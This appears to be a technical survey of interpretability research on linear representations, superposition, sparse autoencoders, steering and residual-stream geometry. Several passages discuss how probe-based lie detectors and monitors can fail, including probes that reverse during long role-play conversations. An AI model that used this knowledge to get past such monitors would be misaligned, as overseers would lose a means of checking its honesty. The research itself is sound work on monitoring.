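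The same information can also have different effects in a model's weights and in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave the name first, then asked it to choose the name that matched a description. Its accuracy was near zero, but it was almost always right when the same sentences were in its prompt instead. Fine-tuning did about as well as prompting when the researchers added reversals and other inferences, written by a language model, to the training text. Weights can therefore support answers in both directions, but training on one direction may not be enough.

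The cache and fine-tuning also differ in capacity. A cache holds only what fits in the context window, while fine-tuning can draw on any number of examples but has to fit what it learns into a fixed number of weights. Chlon and Huang compared the two in a transformer with 104,194 weights that learned linear functions, measuring how many bits each method saved in predicting 16 new examples. When all the earlier examples fitted in the window, the cache saved 2.7 to 7.0 bits more, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. Fine-tuning overtook the cache at 128 examples when the window held eight, and at 256 when it held 16.

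## Features as directions, and how many can fit

A model passes whatever it draws from its weights or cache to later layers by adding vectors to the residual stream. Those layers read the stream through inner products, so they could easily use a feature that has its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode features this way, as directions. If this holds for how French a text is, a linear probe can read that property from the stream, and adding a vector along the right direction makes the model more likely to write French.

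### Versions of the hypothesis

In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Such regularities were less dependable than they first seemed. Lee and colleagues report that one set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The term "linear representation hypothesis" spread after *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues, stated that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

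The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses have linear directions. This is almost certainly false, because some models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is that some features have linear directions. Many experiments support it, but it doesn't predict whether the next feature someone studies will have one, and finding a feature without one wouldn't refute it.

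Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, made the idea more exact with counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept, as "king" and "queen" do. Their later work distinguishes three claims about such a concept:

- Subspace: the differences between the members of each pair all lie in one shared subspace.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
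- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept in the model's output.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that three claims about a concept can be unified if we measure angles with a particular "causal inner product". The claims are that the concept corresponds to a direction, that a linear probe can detect it, and that adding a vector to the activations can change it. The proof covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding. It also requires the concept to be defined by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, and the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious counterpart to pair it with.

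In other layers, a direction can pass the measurement and intervention tests even though the model doesn't use it. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for English texts and −1 for French ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every text, but the model would write English if it rose to 1. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1), which separates the two languages perfectly. Replacing a French text's component along this direction with an English text's component changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then switches to English, because the edit has moved information about the language into the second number, a pathway that is dormant without the intervention. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe this problem, which other researchers identified in 2024, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

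### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues tie each claim to a model, location, feature and dataset, rather than asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. They count a feature as linearly represented if some linear map from the activations predicts it with an average error below a set tolerance.

In GPT-J and the open model OLMo 7B, a single linear map could compute the vector for a country's capital from the vector for the country. The same approach failed for companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learn both relations well. Relations tended to be linear when their subjects and objects often occurred together in the training data, but this correlation may not be causal.

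The dataset partly defines the feature. One study of "gender" used word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question". A direction that works on one dataset may not work on the other.

Theory and experiment don't match well on where linear directions appear. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, traced these directions to the combined effect of next-token prediction and gradient descent. Like the proof about counterfactual pairs, their analysis applies to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear directions in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this pattern as an open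 problem. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which fits the mixed evidence better than calling it true or false.

### Writing a feature and reading it back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into a claim about how a model writes features and a claim about how it can read them. The first is linear representation. An activation vector f is a weighted sum

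f = Σ zᵢaᵢ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is its representation vector. The second claim is linear accessibility. For each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with f is close to zᵢ.

Substituting the sum into the inner product gives

bᵢ · f = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all the other features. For the reading to equal zᵢ, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1 and the last sum must be close to zero. That sum is the interference. If any of the other features may occur, in any combination, bᵢ has to be nearly perpendicular to all of their representation vectors. But nothing in the equation requires the representation vectors to be perpendicular to one another.

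Suppose the representation vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "happy" is (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The cat probe (1, −1) is perpendicular to "happy", and the happy probe (0, 1) is perpendicular to "cat". A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3 has the activation 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). The cat probe returns 5 − 3 = 2 and the happy probe returns 3, so both are right. If we had used the representation vector for "cat" as its own probe, it would have returned 5 instead of 2.

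A direction that measures a feature perfectly can be a poor one for steering it. Adding (1, 0) to the activation steers the cat feature alone, raising the cat reading by 1 and leaving the happy reading unchanged. Adding the cat probe, (1, −1), raises the cat reading by 2 but also lowers the happy reading by 1.

A feature's representation vector and its probe can be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues start with unit vectors cᵢ, p and q, all nearly perpendicular to one another. They add a multiple of p to each cᵢ to get the representation vector aᵢ, and the same multiple of q to get the probe bᵢ. If the multiple is 3, then aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Any two representation vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, because most of their length comes from p, while a feature's probe and representation vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. The probes still work because they are nearly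 perpendicular to p, so the added 3p barely changes their readings.

In this arrangement, small overlaps among the starting vectors cause up to 16 times as much interference. It also needs vectors longer than 1. Garg and colleagues show that if all the vectors have a length of about 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must be close to its own representation vector, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

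### Three features in two dimensions

A space holds only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. With two features in two dimensions, probes could remove all the interference, but with a third feature they could not. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which makes some overlap unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A decoder here is any procedure that turns the activation back into feature strengths.

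Their example places three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two have an inner product of −0.5. Let each vector serve as its own probe, and let a threshold replace negative readings with zero:

| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Activation | Readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
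| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the threshold removes all the interference. When two are equally active, the decoder identifies both but outputs each at half its strength. If one of the two is much weaker, it is missing from the output. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, so the activation is the same as for a text with none of the features, and no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

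Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once. Shi and colleagues show this with two features on a single line, where the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Suppose each occurs independently in 1% of texts. A decoder that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second is wrong only when both occur, which happens in one text in 10,000. This decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance in each feature, while the best linear probe accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

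In a 2022 report, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress sparse features through a narrow layer. The networks gave some features their own dimension, dropped others and arranged the directions of the rest in shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. These features were mostly independent, unlike those of real text. When features often occur together, overlap can help. If "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, a text about one raises the reading for the other, which is usually right. But Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that a model also has to handle phrases such as "Christmas in July", where one feature occurs without the other.

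Evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect if features outnumbered neurons. However, a neuron would also respond to two features if their directions were perpendicular but not aligned with individual neurons, and small networks sometimes develop neurons like this even when they have enough neurons for every feature. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large models a hypothesis.

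### How many features fit

Let m be the number of features and d the number of dimensions. A classical result, the Welch bound, limits how far apart m unit vectors can be. Some pair must have an inner product, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 0.5, so no arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap than the triangle. In a stream 768 numbers wide, as in the small transformer described earlier, the bound is about 0.035 for 10,000 features and 0.036 for a million. This small increase suggests that the number of directions isn't the main constraint. The number of features active at once, k, matters more, because small overlaps add up when many features are active together.

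If the decoder can be nonlinear, results from compressed sensing apply. Up to a constant factor, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to exactly recover every combination of k active features out of m. The decoder searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. It has to run a separate search for each input, which a single transformer layer cannot do.

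Linear probes are cheaper to use but need more room. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed for fixed probes to read all m features with an error below ε, whichever k are active. They prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough, and that at least

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

are necessary, again up to constant factors that depend on ε. The requirement is nearly quadratic in k. Doubling the number of active features almost quadruples the width that linear probes need, but only about doubles the width for nonlinear decoding. The number of stored features has much less effect, since going from a million to a trillion only doubles log m. A layer can therefore store exponentially more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once.

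The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. It assigns each feature a vector of length 1 whose d entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flips, and uses the same vector as the feature's probe. The chance that two of these vectors overlap by more than a small amount μ falls exponentially with dμ², so about log m / μ² dimensions are enough to fit m vectors with no pair overlapping by more than μ. If k features are active with strengths of at most 1, the total interference is at most kμ. Setting μ to ε/k keeps the error to at most ε and makes the required number of dimensions about k² log m / ε².

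The proof of the lower limit has to cover every possible arrangement, including those in which the probes differ from the representation vectors. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Put all the inner products bᵢ · aⱼ in an m × m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The rank of the table is at most d, because it comes from vectors with d entries.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon states that a table with ones on the diagonal and low rank must have a large entry somewhere else. If d is too small, this applies to every sufficiently large group of features, so each such group contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k.
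3. Draw a point for each feature and join the pairs that interfere. Since no large group is free of joined pairs, Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that there are many lines.
4. Some probe must then interfere with at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction.
5. Activate those k features together. Their combined interference exceeds ε, so the probe fails.

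Garg and colleagues show that the threshold in the triangle example does not get around this limit, at least for features that are either present or absent. Adding a constant to a probe's reading and passing the result through an increasing function cannot change which texts score higher than others. So if a probe cannot separate texts with a feature from texts without it, a single neuron that reads in the same way cannot either.

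### Typical inputs

The k² requirement comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. In ordinary text, some of the interference would be positive and some negative, so much of it would cancel. For random directions, the sum of k overlaps typically grows with √k instead of k. Vompa uses this to show that about k log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read any given combination of active features with high probability.

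The difference is large in practice. Consider a case with a million features, ten of them active, and an acceptable error of 0.5, just small enough to tell a strength of 1 from a strength of 0. The random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 22,000 dimensions to guarantee that accuracy for every combination. Vompa's formula, without noise, gives about 1,500 dimensions with a 1% chance of failure. For comparison, each stream vector in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 7,168 dimensions.

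Vompa assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Training probably relates the two, so the cancellation could be better or worse than the formula predicts. The worst-case result is the safer guide for a monitor that has to work on inputs chosen by an adversary.

Both results concern storing and reading features, but a layer also has to compute new features from the stored ones, which takes more room. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer has only as many probes as it has neurons, so it cannot read out exponentially many features separately. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs far more width to compute the results than to store them.

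### Sparse autoencoders

In the examples so far, we chose the directions ourselves. In a trained model they are unknown, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of strengths z, usually several times longer than h. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix D:

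z = ReLU(Eh + e) and ĥ = Dz + b

Here E, e, D and b are the autoencoder's own weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between them. The triangle example is a tiny autoencoder of this kind if its three vectors serve as both the rows of E and the columns of D. The activation (1, 0) then gives the strengths (1, 0, 0), which rebuild (1, 0).

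Researchers train the autoencoder without labels and name its features afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and this feature later led the model to identify itself as the bridge. Others responded to security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy and deception. These results suggested that researchers might eventually list everything a model represents.

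Several findings have since weakened that hope. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Some features also have unexpected gaps. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A detector based on the S feature would then miss that word without any sign of a problem.

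An autoencoder may score well without finding the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave this line of research a lower priority.

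Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders and found that their usefulness depends heavily on the task and on what they are compared with. In one test, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Directions found by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same procedure applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Still, simple directions are hard to beat when researchers already know which feature they want. Autoencoders are more useful for finding features that researchers didn't know to look for.

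The capacity results help explain one limit of standard autoencoders. Their encoders compute an inner product for each feature and apply a threshold, so they have the same limits as linear probes. Vompa notes that a transformer can, in principle, search nonlinearly over several layers. A model could then pack features more densely than a standard autoencoder can read. Vompa's alternative encoder compares the reconstructed vector with the original and corrects the feature strengths several times.

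An autoencoder's encoder and decoder often learn different vectors for the same feature, and researchers have wondered which is the true direction. The distinction between reading and writing also resolves this question. In Garg and colleagues' account, the encoder's vector is a probe and the decoder's is a representation vector, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

Editing a feature through an autoencoder can do unintended damage because the rebuilt vector never matches the original perfectly. Suppose the original vector h is (3, 4), the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 3.5), and we want to add 2 to a feature whose direction is (1, 0). Editing the rebuilt vector gives the model (5, 3.5), which accidentally changes the second number. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change, (2, 0), to the original vector, which gives (5, 4).

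### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Probes and autoencoders rely on a direction keeping its meaning from one text to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested whether this holds in Google's Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They recorded the stream vector at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

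The margin summarises the probe's performance. It is the sum, over all the questions, of the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one scores −1, the question contributes 3. If they score −1 and 1.5, it contributes −2.5. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rank non-factual answers above factual ones.

In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of reversed answers followed. The margin turned negative, but perhaps only because the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. For the main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the probe's training data, so that its direction had to work under both sets of instructions.

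They then replayed two long conversations written by other models. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe separated the answers to general science questions throughout, but the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

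A long context can change activations even if it contains nothing relevant. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) added meaningless padding of the same length as a useful prompt and found that this also altered the geometry of the residual stream and made probes transfer less well. But length alone cannot explain the reversals in Gemma, because the margin for general questions stayed positive after the same conversations.

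The model's role seems to matter more. When the replayed text was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a conscious language model had a smaller effect than the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was playing a role, not that its beliefs had changed. Asking the model to criticise its earlier answers about chakras moved the margin part of the way back.

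The experiment used the same probe direction in every test, so it shows that answers moved along that direction, but not whether the model had begun to encode factuality along a different one. Researchers could check this by training a second probe on answers given late in the conversation and comparing the two probes. The original direction may also have encoded something like what the current speaker would accept as true all along, rather than factuality.

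An earlier conversation can also change the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate probe on the activations just before the model answers. Steering the activations along this probe's direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the conversation about chakras. For the questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

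The study covered only a few conversations, and most of its results come from one family of models. The reversals were weaker in Gemma 3 12B and mostly absent in Gemma 3 4B, so they may be more common in larger models. The main probe read activations after the answer had already appeared, so its results are not evidence that the direction influenced what the model said.

Even so, the findings are a serious problem for using a fixed probe as a lie detector. By the end of the chakra conversation, such a probe would tend to approve the false claims and flag the true ones. Testing it on general questions would not reveal the fault, because it still classified those correctly. Adding one kind of unusual context to the training data is not enough either, since training on opposite day did not prevent the reversals. A probe would have to pass tests on the topic under discussion, late in conversations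 like the ones it will monitor.

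## What angles, lengths and axes mean in the residual stream

A probe's direction is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. The transformer's design gives no meaning to individual coordinates, because we can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does. So we can't assume that coordinate 17 tracks one property and coordinate 18 another.

### Rotating the stream

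Suppose a layer reads the stream vector (3, 4) with the row (1, 2), which gives 11. If we rotate both by 90°, they become (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and their inner product is still 11. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the rule for a whole model. Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ the matrix that reverses it. Each matrix W that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, becomes WRᵀ, and each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW. R also rotates the embedding vectors. Every stream vector h then becomes Rh, and a reading matrix computes WRᵀRh, which equals Wh. The queries, keys, values and neuron activations therefore stay the same, and so does the output.

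Normalisation has to be compatible with the rotation. RMSNorm, which many current models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves. But most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains distinguish every coordinate, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it allows reordering, but the signs can only be flipped all at once.

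These restrictions come from how a model stores its numbers and don't limit what it can compute. If we multiply the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector, we can rotate the residual stream freely again. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does the same for LayerNorm by also moving the subtraction of the average into neighbouring layers. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, compares this freedom to the gauge symmetries of physics, in which many mathematical descriptions represent the same physical state.

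The freedom to rotate the residual stream helps with compressing models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotations to remove extreme activations from Meta's Llama 2 70B, then stored its weights and activations with 4 bits per number. The compressed model kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples in the prompt.

A coordinate's number is meaningful only within a particular model. Coordinate 17 in one model may correspond to coordinate 203 with the opposite sign in another. Sweeney reordered the coordinates of a small Qwen model's residual stream, flipped some of their signs, and changed a sentiment-classification LoRA adapter to match. The adapter's accuracy was 94.4%, almost the same as before, but it fell to 52.3% when the changes to the adapter left out the sign flips. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their coordinates in place,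 but Sweeney found stable matches for only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates between separately pretrained models.

The neurons inside an MLP are different. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating their activations would change the output.

### Coordinates that stand out

Trained models favour some coordinates of the stream, even though nothing in the design requires it. Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream 1,280 numbers wide. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had values above 6 or below −6. If features had random directions, each would contribute only about 1/36 of its length to a typical coordinate.

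They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the average squared deviation. A few extreme values raise it sharply. The coordinates of a randomly chosen direction behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's stream vectors scored far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high score is therefore evidence of favoured coordinates, though a score of 3 doesn't rule them out.

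The researchers tested LayerNorm first, because it treats coordinates separately. Replacing it with an RMSNorm that had a single gain left the extreme values in place. They then considered rounding errors, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating a finished model barely changed its predictions, so the model could run without its favoured coordinates.

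Two further models had rotations built in during training. In the first, all layers computed in the same axes, but a fixed rotation separated these from the stream's axes. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, while the extreme values reappeared in the axes where the layers computed. In the second, every read and write had its own random rotation, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Favoured coordinates therefore seem to emerge when many layers share the same axes. Both models performed as well as the original, so these coordinates are not necessary for good performance.

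Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the standard method for updating weights, after ruling out other explanations. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent steps along (3, 4), but Adam's first step is along (1, 1) because it divides each number by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is the direction of (3, 4) in the old axes. So Adam's path depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights.

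### Tests with other optimisers

Elhage and colleagues did not train a model without Adam, but Caples and Neuhaus did in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a 12-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis of the model's activations rose to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, which treat all directions alike, it stayed at about 3. Although the SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps, it reached the same loss, so worse training cannot explain the difference.

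Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a similar pattern in a larger GPT-2-type model. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight separately, and about 3 with SGD. Their SGD model predicted text less well, which weakens that comparison. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's rescaling and then rotates the update back. Combined with a modified softmax in attention, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. This is strong evidence that Adam's rescaling in the stored axes causes the high kurtosis, because OrthoAdam keeps the rescaling and changes only the axes.

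The choice of axes can still matter for training. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of the parameter space, although some structured rotations do no harm or even help. Rotating only the stream, as Elhage and colleagues did, is a much more limited change.

Newer optimisers also differ in whether they depend on the choice of axes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) proved that rotations inside a product of two weight matrices do not affect how Muon and Shampoo train the product, but do affect how Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor train it. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so we can rotate both matrices together without changing the head. Singh trained two models that differed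 only by such rotations. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and their products differed by 56% at the end of training. This result concerns axes inside a head, so it supports the account of the residual stream only indirectly.

Switching optimisers after pretraining may have little effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam in fine-tuning. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four benchmarks, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were close to ties. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already have whatever favoured coordinates pretraining produced, and nothing about Muon should specifically remove them.

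### Which inner product gives angles their meaning?

Rotation changes coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. The last step of the model also allows changes that alter angles without affecting the model's behaviour, so that behaviour does not determine the angles between differences of unembedding vectors. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first gain of the final normalisation. If the model has a separate embedding matrix, every token keeps its score. But two differences between unembedding vectors that were (1, 1) and (1, −1), and so perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

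The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch corrects for this. Let Σ be the average, over the vocabulary, of each unembedding vector's outer product with itself. The new inner product of two vectors u and v is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

If Σ was the identity matrix before the change, it has 4 and 1 on its diagonal afterwards. The causal inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is then (2 × 2)/4 − (1 × 1)/1 = 0, so the directions are perpendicular again. Park, Choe and Veitch wanted a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Their proof covers only the last layer because Σ comes from the unembedding, and Σ may not describe how earlier layers use a vector.

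Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether this geometry helps to carry a concept's direction from one language to another. They compared a standard method, which finds the rotation that best matches the two languages' representations, with a version that first rescaled the vectors using Σ. As a control, they built matrices that stretched space by the same amounts as Σ but along random directions.

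Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real Σ beat the standard method in 50.3% of cases and the false ones in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). Any benefit therefore seems to come from spectral regularisation, which here means damping the directions with the most variance, whatever they represent. The benefit was very small in both cases, with an average gain in cosine similarity of only about 0.001.

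This is good evidence against one use of the causal inner product but not against the theorem, because the test took its concept directions from activations, and the formula with Σ⁻¹ is suited to unembedding vectors. In the example above, unembedding vectors doubled where activations halved, so the matching formula for activations would use Σ instead.

### Measuring closeness by the output

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, instead treat two final stream vectors as close if they give similar probabilities for the next token. They measure this similarity with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

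Closeness in this sense doesn't follow straight lines in the stream. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.81, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.18 after one text, and the figures for the two cities are swapped after another. If we average the two final vectors, each token's new probability is the square root of the product of its two old ones, rescaled so that the total is one. "Paris" and "Berlin" each get 0.25, and "the" gets 0.5. The midpoint favours what the two predictions have in common. Averaging the probabilities would instead give each city 0.41 and "the" 0.18.

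This second kind of average has its own coordinates, φ. For a final vector λ, φ is the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that λ gives their tokens. Moving along a straight line in φ mixes the predictions at the line's two ends.

The distinction matters for steering because researchers usually steer by adding a probe β to λ, even though β acts on λ through an inner product and so belongs with the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch, and the earlier change of scale shows why. Suppose the state is (1, 1) and the probe is (1, 0), so steering gives (2, 1). In the rewritten model, the same state is (0.5, 1) and the same probe is (2, 0), so steering gives (2.5, 1), which is (5, 1) in the original coordinates. The two models make the same predictions before steering, but adding the probe moves the state four times as far in the rewritten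 model.

Dual steering adds the probe to φ instead. Park and colleagues prove that, among all the states with a chosen probe reading, this finds the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original, whenever such a state exists. In practice, they take many small steps Δλ that satisfy

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where ε is a small number and Cov(γ | λ) describes how the unembedding vectors γ vary when we weight them by the current probabilities. The causal inner product uses one Σ for every text, while this matrix changes with the prediction. If the model is nearly certain of one token, the matrix is close to zero in most directions and the equation may have no solution, so Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix.

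One test steered Google's Gemma 3 4B from base verbs to third-person ones after a phrase about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Ordinary steering temporarily moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering also preserved unrelated predictions better on average across several concepts. But ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well, particularly when the direction came from subtracting average activations, and both methods depend on a good probe.

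Park and colleagues also criticise the earlier practice of judging steering by differences between scores. The difference between the scores of "king" and "King" can stay the same while both words become much less likely, because another word's score has risen. Their own method applies directly only to the final vector. Most steering happens in earlier layers, and they leave open which geometry is right for those layers.

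### Angles and lengths in trained models

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, compared residual stream vectors at different tokens in Wikipedia text, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In roughly the last third of the layers, but not earlier, vectors separated by smaller angles tended to give more similar predictions. Ordinary distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, had no stable relation to the predictions at any depth. Haim and McNamee conclude that late in the network, length carries information about the token and its context that does not determine the prediction.

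They tested this with questions such as "Which month comes two months after March?" At the last token, they replaced the direction of the stream vector with the average direction for another answer and kept the vector's length. In the late layers, this moved the model towards the new answer. Changing only the length had little effect at any layer.

In the final step, the unembedding turns the stream vector into a score for each token. Multiplying the vector by a positive number multiplies all the scores by it, so the same token stays on top, but the probabilities change. For example, doubling scores of 2 and 1 changes the probabilities from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. Most models normalise the stream before the unembedding, so in those models scaling the vector doesn't change the probabilities either. A stream vector's length matters more for how much later layers can change its direction.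 Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns it by 45°, while adding (0, 1) to (10, 0) turns it by only about 6°.

In the early layers, replacing the starting month's vector with another month's worked only when both direction and length changed. The cosine between early vectors may therefore leave out something the model uses. The interventions covered only one kind of task, so the roles of angle and length may be less distinct in others.

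### Moving towards the output

If late angles track predictions, we might expect each layer to turn the stream steadily towards its final direction. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, using six models with 1,024 texts each. At every layer, they compared the stream vector at the last token with its own final state and with the final states of the other 1,023 texts. They called another text's final state a competitor if it was closer to the vector than the vector's own final state was.

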